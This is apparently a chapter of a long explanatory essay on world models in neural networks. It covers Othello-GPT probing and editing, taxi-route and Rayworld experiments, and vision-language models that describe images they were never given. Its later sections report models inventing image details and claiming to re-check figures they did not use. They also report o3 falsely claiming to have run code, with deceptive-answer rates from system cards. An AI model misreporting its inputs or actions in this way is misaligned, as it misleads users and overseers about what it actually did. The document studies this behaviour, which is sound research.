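In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the enclosed discs change colour. If Black opens at E3, the white disc at E4 turns black. If White answers at D3, the black disc at D4 turns white. The move list "E3, D3" includes neither disc that changed colour, but the next legal moves depend on both.

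Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made of random legal moves. It received no information about the rules or the layout of the board, only a separate token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. To check for memorisation, they removed all games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained the network again. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

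Linear probes for "black", "white" or "empty" misread more than 20% of the squares, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misread as few as 1.7%, against about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then used these more complex probes to edit the board, changing the activations x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from a board with one disc flipped, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because information about the original board otherwise came back.

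If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's eight most likely moves and counted the squares wrongly included or missed. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Retrieval of similar games does not easily explain this second result, since no game in the training data could have led to those boards.

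However, the complex probes were a weakness. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls being unimpressed because such probes might be computing the board state themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely answered this objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by training linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

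The choice of labels matters because Black and White take turns. Suppose the network stores m = +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and m = −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × t = +1, and no weighted sum of m and t can reproduce that product. A linear probe for "black" therefore fails even if the network stores m perfectly.

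The new labels made editing simple. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, with 0.02 errors. Mitchell and several collaborators tried and failed to disprove the findings. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

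### A board assembled from local rules

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it cannot update the board after each move, as a person would, in a game of up to 60 moves. In 2024 a group of student researchers found that it instead computes the board using many separate rules that each apply to a small area. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes a neuron that activates when a player has just taken A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. The neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is wrong in some positions, where other neurons have to correct it.

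In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the network such rules describe. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Trees at most four questions deep explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer five.

They also switched off the neurons linked to one particular pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a square legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern. When a different pattern made the same square legal, this happened in only 0.8% of positions. These neurons therefore affect the output as expected, but in most positions other parts of the network also support the move.

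Mitchell compares this "bag of heuristics" to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' motions. The heuristics predict well, but they aren't abstract, and Othello-GPT could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board. That objection is reasonable if a world model must be compact and general, but the definition used here does not require that, and local rules are one way to compute the state of a board. Othello-GPT is a small example of the third view because it combines many learned rules to represent one particular board.

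The network does not always rely on the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and a simpler calculation.

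*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) also provides some evidence that the board representation is more abstract than its local rules suggest. It trained each network on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, enclosed discs disappear instead of changing colour. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as a probe trained on that game. Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions that encoded the two boards then looked unrelated, but a single rotation aligned them closely, with a similarity of 0.98 compared with 0.68 for random directions. Because the networks had trained on both games, these results do not show that they could apply a known board to a new game.

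### Streets that cannot exist

Othello-GPT learned from random games, which cover the rules unusually well. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on a messier case, directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. One learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast", but no map. The real street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

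Both networks did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were possible, and the shortest-route network found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. A linear probe correctly identified the current intersection in 91% of cases for the shortest-route network and 99% for the random-walk network.

The researchers then applied the two sequence tests described earlier. The compression test uses pairs of routes to the same intersection. The shortest-route network passed it in 10% of cases and the random-walk network in 50%. The distinction test uses routes to different places. The shortest-route network found 20% of the differences in what could come next, while the random-walk network found practically all of them.

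The shortest-route network was at a disadvantage because the test routes wandered around the city, unlike any it was trained on. The random-walk network did not have this disadvantage. Its result depends on how probable a turn must be to count as allowed, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1% or more. No threshold they tried made it pass both tests. At one in a million, for example, it passed the compression test 99% of the time but found only 11% of the real differences.

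The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route did not fit. Some streets on the resulting map supposedly ran northwest but left the intersection facing east, and others would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random slips.

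The researchers tested the practical consequences by adding detours. When they replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still completed every journey when 10% of its turns were replaced, and 74% of journeys when 75% were replaced. A network with an incoherent map can therefore be robust to detours if its training covered enough of the city.

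Two versions of Othello-GPT scored very differently on the same tests. The one trained on random games passed the compression test 98% of the time. The one that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games almost never passed, and with 10% detours it finished only 5% of games legally. The rules are hard to learn from expert games because legal but terrible moves are about as rare in them as illegal ones. Whether the same architecture learns a coherent state can therefore depend on its training data.

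Vafa, Chang and colleagues later applied a related approach to planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, it did not recover Newton's law of gravity, and the formulas that best described its answers differed between samples of solar systems. This counts against the idea that accurate prediction leads a network to the underlying law. As with the balls at unfamiliar speeds, it is weaker evidence about whether the network tracks the state. A network can do that without a general law, just as Johannes Kepler described the orbits correctly before Newton explained them.

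### Forcing an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity searched for illegal chess moves by having a program play White, always legally, against the network as Black. In the most effective attack, the program picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Against a network trained on ten million random games, this produced an illegal move in 97% of games. Random moves by White did so in 67%, and moves the network would have chosen for White did so in 17%. These figures count every game with at least one illegal move, so the error rate per move is much lower.

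Another attack chose moves to make a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. If the network based its replies on the board that the probe reads, the attack should have caused more illegal moves than random play. It caused fewer, in 54% of games. The probe and the network's replies evidently depended on partly different information.

### Reading a state and setting it

In Othello, researchers could both read the board from the network's internal state and change it there. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, asked when the two abilities occur together. They studied editability, meaning whether setting a network's internal state to a new scene yields the output that scene would produce. They used the same kind of transformer, about the size of Othello-GPT, and varied the world it learned.

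Four of the worlds were versions of Othello. In the standard game, a move flips 2.2 discs on average. In the second version, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, so flips are rarer, at 0.27 per move. The third has this same placement rule but no flipping. The fourth keeps the standard placement rule but removes flipping, so every game fills in the same checkerboard pattern in a different order.

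The other worlds were versions of Rayworld, a simulation in which two discs glide in straight lines across a flat area. The network receives a row of 128 numbers per frame, one for each ray that spreads out from a fixed observer. A ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it misses both. The only cues to a disc's distance are how many rays it covers and which disc blocks the other. The simulator's state s contains eight numbers, the position and velocity of each disc in two dimensions. In a version called blink, discs vanish at random for 1 to 12 frames, so the network has to keep track of their positions while they are invisible.

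To test an edit, the researchers flipped one disc on an Othello board after 20 moves, or moved one Rayworld disc to a new place without changing its velocity, and used the simulator to compute the correct next output. They compared three ways of making the same change inside the network. In the formulas below, z stands for the activations, s* for the target state and z* for the edited activations.

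**Pseudoinverse injection** uses a linear probe, f(z) = Wz + b:

z* = z + αW⁺(s* − f(z)).

The term in brackets is the difference between the target and the probe's current reading. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, converts this difference into the smallest change in activations that would correct the reading, and α scales the change. Suppose there are two activations, z = (3, 4), and the probe adds the first to twice the second, so it reads 11. To make it read 16, the formula with α = 1 adds (1, 2). The new activations are (4, 6), so the probe now reads 4 + 12 = 16.

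**Gradient steering** uses a probe with a hidden layer and moves the activations towards the target in 100 small steps, much as in the first Othello experiments:

z ← z − η∇L(f_MLP(z), s*),

where η is the size of a step and L is the probe's error.

**The inverse map** works in the other direction:

z* = g(s*).

Here g is a small network that learns to predict activations from the simulator's state. The researchers replace the activations at one layer with g's prediction, then run the remaining layers. None of the three methods trains on examples of edits and their correct results.

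They scored an edit on the part of the output that it should change:

Edit Index = (d_unedited − d_edited) / (d_unedited + d_edited),

where each d is the distance from the network's prediction to the correct output for the unedited or the edited scene. If the prediction is 0.4 away from the old scene and 0.1 away from the new one, the index is 0.3 / 0.5 = +0.6. A perfect edit scores +1, and an edit with no effect scores close to −1. Brodjian and colleagues counted an edit as successful if it scored at least +0.4 and also reduced the error over the whole output by at least a quarter.

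The table shows some of their results. The first two columns of numbers give the accuracy of a linear probe, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a fixed guess. The other three give the Edit Index for each method.

| World | Probe on raw input | Probe on trained network | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
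| Easier placement, flipping | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Easier placement, no flipping | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld | 0.305 | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, blink | 0.216 | 0.907 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |

### Why a readable board can have no effect

The probe reads the state well in every row, but the edits range from near success to complete failure. The checkerboard version of Othello shows one way this can happen. In that version, a disc's square always determines its colour, so a probe that detects which squares are occupied can also identify every colour. It scores a perfect 1.000 even on an untrained network. The trained network never needs to track colour separately, and changing what the probe reads has almost no effect on the network's moves.

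In the version with easier placement and no flipping, the legal moves do depend on colour, yet all three editing methods failed. The editing method was part of the problem. When the researchers fitted the inverse map only to activations from move 20, instead of all moves together, its Edit Index rose from −0.03 to +0.86. This map also worked two moves earlier or later, but failed at odd-numbered moves, when it was the other player's turn. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a state, because a better editing method might have found it.

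In standard Othello, edits made with pseudoinverse injection and the inverse map work best around the fourth and fifth of the eight layers and fail from the sixth onward, although probes can read the board just as well in the later layers. By then the network seems to have already used the board and to be working out the moves. Balogh and Jelasity trained their chess probes on the last layer, so they may have missed a board that the network uses earlier.

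### Why the inverse map worked where steering failed

In Rayworld, after pseudoinverse injection, the linear probe decodes exactly the new position, but the disc in the predicted frame hardly moves. Using the inverse map instead puts the disc in roughly the right place. Some pattern of activations therefore makes the network draw the disc at the new position, but changing the activations along the probes' directions does not produce that pattern.

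Brodjian and colleagues propose that the network's early layers shift the pattern of lit rays from recent frames and its later layers refine the result into the next frame, without ever computing where the discs are in two dimensions. To test this, they sent each layer's activations straight to the output. A rough version of the next frame appeared by the third layer, and most of the frame by the fifth. The inverse map starts to work at about the same depth. On this account, the map works by writing an approximate next frame into the network, which the remaining layers then sharpen.

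Other results support this. Steering improved when the probe's target resembled what the observer sees. In a version with eight rays, gradient steering scored −0.07 with exact positions as the target, between +0.35 and +0.39 when the researchers divided the area into an even grid, and +0.59 when they grouped positions that light the same rays. They also trained a separate small network to draw the next frame directly from the simulator's state. It scored +0.61, about the same as the inverse map, so a map of that size can turn positions into pictures without the transformer.

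The inverse map's success therefore shows that researchers can control the transformer through a simulator's state, but it is not evidence that the transformer represents positions. The researchers give the map the positions, and the map itself may translate them into a picture. The map does more than copy stored examples, since averaging the activations from the ten most similar training states gave only +0.33.

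Blink is the version closest to a cat out of view. A probe with a hidden layer scored 0.809 on its raw frames, 0.870 on an untrained network and 0.979 on the trained one. In the other versions that used the simulator's exact positions as the target, training added less than 0.03. Blink's larger gain suggests that the trained network retains information about discs that have vanished. The editing test provides less evidence about these discs, because it included only edits that changed at least two rays in the next frame, and moving a disc that stayed hidden would have changed none.

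### From "decodable" to "modelled"

These experiments weaken the argument that a network models whatever a probe can read from it. The information may already be in the input, as on the checkerboard. The network may also contain the information but base its prediction on a different description of the scene, as seems to happen in Rayworld. By the definition used here, the Rayworld network may have an internal model of the coming picture but not of the discs' positions. Standard Othello provides much stronger evidence of a model, because training raises the probe's score well above the input baseline, and steering along the probe's own directions correctly changes which moves the network predicts are legal.

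Brodjian and colleagues relate the difference to what prediction requires. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for every u,

where u stands for later inputs from outside, such as the position of the camera. A network that keeps track of the causal state, a close relative of the belief states discussed earlier, can predict as well as possible without representing any further detail. In standard Othello, flipping leaves few shortcuts that are simpler than the board itself. In Rayworld, the discs move in straight lines and the observer never moves, so a network can predict the next frame from recent frames without working out positions.

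If this explanation is right, letting the camera go anywhere next should make a state closer to the true positions more useful, because the network would have to prepare for every view. The researchers tested this by drawing each frame of the eight-ray version from a different viewpoint. The network had to compute its internal state before it received the next viewpoint, then draw the frame from that state alone. Pseudoinverse injection rose from +0.21 to +0.55, and gradient steering from −0.07 to +0.42. When the network could look back at all earlier frames after learning the viewpoint, the gain disappeared. With 128 rays the improvement was smaller, and neither method reached +0.4.

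A movable camera is thus not enough to make a network keep a state of the scene if the network can still read the old frames. This access also limits how long an edit lasts. Applying the inverse map once in standard Rayworld moved the disc to its new place, with an Edit Index of +0.61. One frame later, the index was −0.63 because the network had read the original frames again and returned the disc to its old path.

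The researchers made the change last by changing the earlier frames too. They calculated where the moved disc would have been in each one, used the inverse map to make the network redraw those frames, and let it continue from there. The disc then stayed on its new path for the 15 frames they generated. In a transformer like this one, the earlier frames are part of the state, so editing only the current activations leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

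## Descriptions of images that were never supplied

The experiments with Othello and Rayworld compare a network's internal state with a true one, but an X-ray that was never supplied has no true state. If a model describes it anyway, the details can only come from the question and from what the model learned in training. The model may still have represented a particular X-ray internally, with a shadow in a particular place, or it may have gone straight from the wording of the question to a likely answer.

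### How often models describe a missing image

Asadi and colleagues measured mirages with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions that ask about an image but come without one. The questions cover 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. GPT-5 judged the responses. A response counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

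On average, the models produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions. When the researchers added a common benchmark instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' chat apps than in the versions for programmers, but a prompt that mentioned one attachment brought them back.

The descriptions were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of 98 people. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with anatomical details that suited the tissue it named. Gemini 3 Pro identified a newspaper as Spanish at one reasoning setting and Chinese at another.

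Invented medical images tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, in prompts that mentioned an attachment but did not include one. Overall, diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common than normal findings and refusals combined. The researchers ran this test on only one model, and others may not show the same tendency. GPT-5, for example, described a missing chest X-ray as normal.

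All of these models date from 2025, and later models may behave differently, especially if their developers train against mirages. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the images from questions about charts. The earlier reasoning model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it lacked an image or other important input. Asadi and colleagues still found frequent mirages in GPT-5, so the improvement may not extend to every kind of question. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, June 2026) reported mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 vision-language models, in a test that included blank and unrelated images.

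### High scores without pictures

Asadi and colleagues also gave four of the models six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the images. On average, the models' accuracy without images was between 70% and 80% of their accuracy with them, and the figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual tests.

These percentages don't account for lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered about 44% of questions correctly without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept to 52%, which is still a lot for a test of visual understanding.

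To see what the images contributed, the researchers removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without an image. About a quarter of the questions remained. On MMMU-Pro, which covers university subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of the remaining questions correctly with the images, so it must have used them. On MicroVQA, which covers microscope images, it answered only 15.4% correctly, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The score is low partly because this method keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, but the images evidently did little to correct that answer. Marcus's claim that something is deeply wrong with visual understanding fits the microscope questions better than the university ones.

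The chest X-ray result that Marcus cited came from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with about 3 billion parameters. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so a model can write a convincing account of an X-ray without being trained on images. Because its training questions came from the same source as the test questions, it could learn which answers tended to be correct there.

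In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three tests than when they asked the same questions without mentioning the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. The researchers suggest that a model works differently when it behaves as though an image exists, and can then use patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing.

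That difference need not involve a picture, because the extra instruction may make the model more cautious or make the prompt less like the test questions in its training data. Naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that familiarity with the test matters. Asadi and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, and they describe their account of the mechanism as an inference.

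### Looking for a picture in the activations

*Mirage Probes* looks inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. It studies responses to questions that do come with an image, because a model can also ignore an image it has. Since the response alone does not reveal whether the model did so, the researchers labelled it by running the same question again without the image:

- If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image "mirage-like".
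- If the response without the image said that the model needed one, they labelled the response with the image "non-mirage-like".
- If the model answered confidently both times but the responses differed, they left the example out.

A probe trained on such labels might learn only which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had another model reword each question four times. They then looked for pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels.

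They trained four kinds of probe on these pairs. The first is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, and the second adds a hidden layer. The third is a weighted sum over all layers at once. The fourth uses the change in activations when the image is present,

Δh = h_image − h_no image.

The table shows results for the first and fourth kinds, both trained on the running list of numbers passed between layers. Guessing would score 50%. The text baseline is a simple classifier that receives only the words of the response.

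| Model | Test | Text baseline | Weighted sum, one layer | Change in activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis | MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The one-layer probe beats the text baseline in every row, but sometimes only slightly. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, a similar probe on the MLP outputs scored 63.3%, below the baseline, though that comparison is based on only 18 training examples. Adding a hidden layer to the probe made little difference, so any signal seems to have a simple form.

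The probe on the change in activations is much more accurate, but comparing it with the text baseline isn't fair. The probe uses activations from the run without the image, while the baseline uses nothing from that run. The label depends on how the model responds in that run, so if the activations include the reply "I can't see an image", they reveal the label almost directly.

The labels also limit what the probes can show. Suppose an X-ray shows no fracture, and the model gives that answer both with and without the image. The response counts as mirage-like even if the model used the X-ray, because the most likely answer also happened to be true. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that the question has a predictable answer, or that its wording tends to make the model answer without an image, without detecting anything about how the model used the image.

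### Text bias or a false image

*Mirage Probes* proposes that two different processes cause mirages. In the first, text bias, the model answers from the question and ignores anything visual. In the second, it constructs a "spurious image" internally and answers as if that image were real. If the second process exists, some mirages are based on an internal representation of the missing picture.

The evidence comes mainly from differences between the tests. The probes generally did best on VQA-RAD, where almost all the questions that led to mirage-like responses seemed to require the image. Another model labeled 2,909 of these questions as requiring the image and 60 as not requiring it. The split was much more even on MMMU-Pro (1,139 and 836) and MedXpertQA (2,413 and 2,399). The researchers suggest that mirages on VQA-RAD mostly involve spurious images, while those on the other tests mix the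 two processes, which makes them harder to classify.

They also measured how much the question's text helps a model find the correct answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, the average was −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. With natural logarithms, an average of 1.20 means the question typically multiplies the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3, and −0.41 means the question typically reduces it by about a third. On VQA-RAD, mirage-like responses were also more common when PHI was low. The researchers conclude that the text cannot be the source of those answers, so the model must be using false visual content.

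This does not follow, because PHI concerns only the correct answer. The wording of a question such as "Where is the fracture?" can by itself make a model confident of a wrong answer. PHI would then be low and the response would still be a mirage, without any spurious image. Also, if the two processes were blurring each other's signals, as proposed, separating the questions that need an image from those that do not should have made the probes more accurate, but their scores stayed between 58% and 61%. The researchers reply that a question that seems to a person to require an image may not require one for a model.

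Probes on the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into numbers, also found no sign of mirages, and neither did probes on the layer that passes those numbers to the language model. This is unsurprising for the matched pairs, because both questions come with the same image and the encoder processes it before the question has any influence. A false image could still form later, in the activations for the text. But the paper's abstract says that such mirages "live in the model's visual representations", and the experiment found no evidence that they do.

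The researchers did not use probes to read what an imagined picture contained, such as which lung had the shadow. They describe the two processes as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to future work. A false claim to have an image is compatible with either process, because a model could be wrong about having an image and still represent one, as people do when they mistake an imagined pattern for a real one.

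### Why training encourages models to fill the gap

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published in October 2026, argues that mirages result from what training rewards. During training, a model receives an image V and a question Q, and the engineers adjust it to give the known answer A a high probability. The paper compares the best possible model that uses images with the best possible model that ignores them. The difference between their average losses is

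I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The difference is therefore the information that the image adds once the model has the question.

Suppose an image always settles the answer to a yes-or-no question. A model that ignores the image but knows how often the answer is "yes" loses a full bit per question if "yes" and "no" are equally common, 0.47 bits if the answer is "yes" 90% of the time, and only 0.08 bits if it is "yes" 99% of the time. When answers are predictable, training therefore does little to make the model use the image. This is much more true for some subjects than others. Across the ten subjects in the paper, having the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

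As noted earlier, ordinary training also leaves a gap, because it never covers missing images. The paper supposes that the model then averages over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ_v p(a | q, v) p(v | q),

where the sum runs over possible images v. People tend to photograph a mole or scan a chest because they suspect something is wrong, so the likely images often show disease. This would explain the bias that Asadi and colleagues found.

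However, a model can satisfy the formula without imagining anything. Suppose that 70% of the training photographs with the question "What is this mole?" show melanoma, and that the model always recognises it. Averaging over the photographs gives "melanoma" a probability of 70%. A model that had learned only how often each answer follows the question would also give it 70%. By the rules of probability, the sum on the right equals p(a | q), the prediction from text alone. The two accounts differ about what happens inside the model, but they predict the same answer to this question.

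The paper also suggests a simpler approximation, in which the model answers about the single most likely image. In the mole example, its diagnosis would then always be melanoma. When Asadi and colleagues repeated their prompts, Gemini 3 Pro gave a range of diagnoses. This does not fit one fixed image, although the model could have answered about a different image in each run.

### Teaching models to say that the image is missing

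To prevent mirages, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* fills the gap in the training data by pairing each question with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind, and one from an unrelated subject. The model learns to answer only when given the right image and to decline otherwise. An earlier stage trains the connection between the vision encoder and the language model to match questions with the right images. That stage does not prevent mirages by itself, and in one model it raised the mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

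The researchers applied both stages to ten open models in 15 training runs. The mirage rate on unsuitable images fell in every run, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. These figures are probably too high, since people checking a sample agreed with only about 60% of the automatic judge's mirage labels. The relative improvement is more reliable, because the human labels ranked the models in the same order.

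Averaged over four runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on unrelated images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind. A model can reject a black image without reading the question, but to reject the wrong chest X-ray it has to check whether the image shows what the question asks about.

After training, the models also declined more questions about suitable images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from declining 2.6% of them to an average of 14.8%, with a range of 3.5% to 25.0% between runs. In the run with the fewest mirages, InternVL3-8B declined 44.3% of the questions that had the right image, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Adjusting how readily a trained model declines can recover some answers, but it also allows more mirages.

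Further experiments showed that the model had to train on unsuitable images to learn to avoid mirages. More training on suitable images alone raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%, and training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about suitable images did not help either. Adding black images eliminated mirages on black images but left the rate at 91.6% on both kinds of wrong image. The learning did carry over to new subjects. When the researchers left one subject out of training at a time, the average mirage rate on the missing subject was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% for training on all ten.

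Another approach leaves the model unchanged and checks the input separately. Miah and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to measure how well the image fit the question, and withheld the answer if the fit was poor. This reduced mirages to 7.5%. Neither method shows whether the original models formed a picture.

### Claiming to look again

A model can falsely say it is looking at an image even when one is present. Models that reason at length often write sentences such as "Let me check the figure again." In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the image influences what a model writes after such a sentence. They let a model reason about one picture, added a sentence of this kind, and replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different correct answer. For example, the first picture might be a bar chart in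 which the red bar is tallest, and the second the same chart with the blue bar tallest. A model that checked the figure again would change its answer from red to blue.

They built 800 such pairs from tests of mathematics and other subjects and tried them on 15 open models. The largest, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, answered 88.8% of questions about the second picture correctly when it received that picture from the start, but only 34.1% after a swap. Versions trained to reason at length did worse than ordinary versions. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, accuracy fell by 48.3 percentage points in the reasoning version and by 17.9 in the ordinary one.

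The second run used only the new picture and the text of the earlier reasoning, so information about the old picture could reach the answer only through that text. In most cases, the models evidently continued from the text instead of checking it against the new picture. This is direct evidence that a model can base a visual report on earlier wording even when the picture provides better evidence.

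When the researchers swapped the image and a user then asked the largest model to look again, its accuracy recovered to 85.4%, so the earlier result does not show that the models could not use the picture. Attention to the image also rose much more after the user's request than after the model's own sentence about checking it. The same instruction to check a picture can therefore lead to different processing depending on whether it comes from the user or appears in the model's reasoning.

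### Claiming to have run code

Models also describe actions that never took place. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI later confirmed that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, and said that training can encourage this when the grading system wrongly rewards a confident answer. In a test with broken browsing tools, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, compared with 11% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting such failures. Anthropic treats invented actions and invented inputs as related problems. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that required unavailable tools and 500 with missing attachments or other gaps.

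A false claim about running code is easier to check than a claim about an imagined picture, because a log shows whether the program ran. Suppose a model falsely says it ran a program that starts with 7, then doubles the number and subtracts 3, four times in a row, and it correctly reports 67. The log can't settle whether the model worked out each value internally (11, 19, 35 and 67), in which case it had a world model of the program, or guessed a plausible number. If the model answered without writing out the steps, researchers could look for 11, 19 and 35 in its activations and change one to see whether the answer changes to match.

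## Scenes that models are asked to imagine

A model's description of an imagined garden is hard to score because, unlike a description of a missing X-ray, it can't be wrong about any input. Researchers therefore prefer instructions that produce a recognisable result when followed correctly but never mention that result.

### Pictures made of letters

One scene to imagine is a capital D turned 90 degrees to the left, with a capital J then attached to the bottom centre. The turn moves the D's straight side from the left to the bottom and its curve from the right to the top. With the J as a handle, the figure looks like an umbrella. Turning the D to the right would instead make a bowl with a hook under it.

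The psychologists Finke, Pinker and Farah used tasks like this in 1989, and many researchers have assumed that people can solve them only by forming a mental picture. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), McCarty and Morales gave 60 such tasks to language models and to 100 people. They took 12 from the 1989 study and invented the other 48 so that those could not have appeared in the models' training data. One of the new tasks combines an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D into a computer mouse.

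Each person heard 15 of the tasks as recordings and answered without drawing anything. Some figures have several reasonable names, such as balloons, a bouquet or ice cream, so another 376 people rated how well each answer described a drawing of the finished figure, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). McCarty and Morales combined these ratings with their own because the raters kept giving high marks to answers such as "bd" that only repeated the letters.

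The people scored 2.85 on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.13, GPT-5 scored 3.35 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.65. None of the four open models reached the human average. People answered "I don't know" 54 times and the models never did, but this explains little of the gap. Even if all 54 answers received the lowest mark, leaving them out would raise the human average by less than 0.1.

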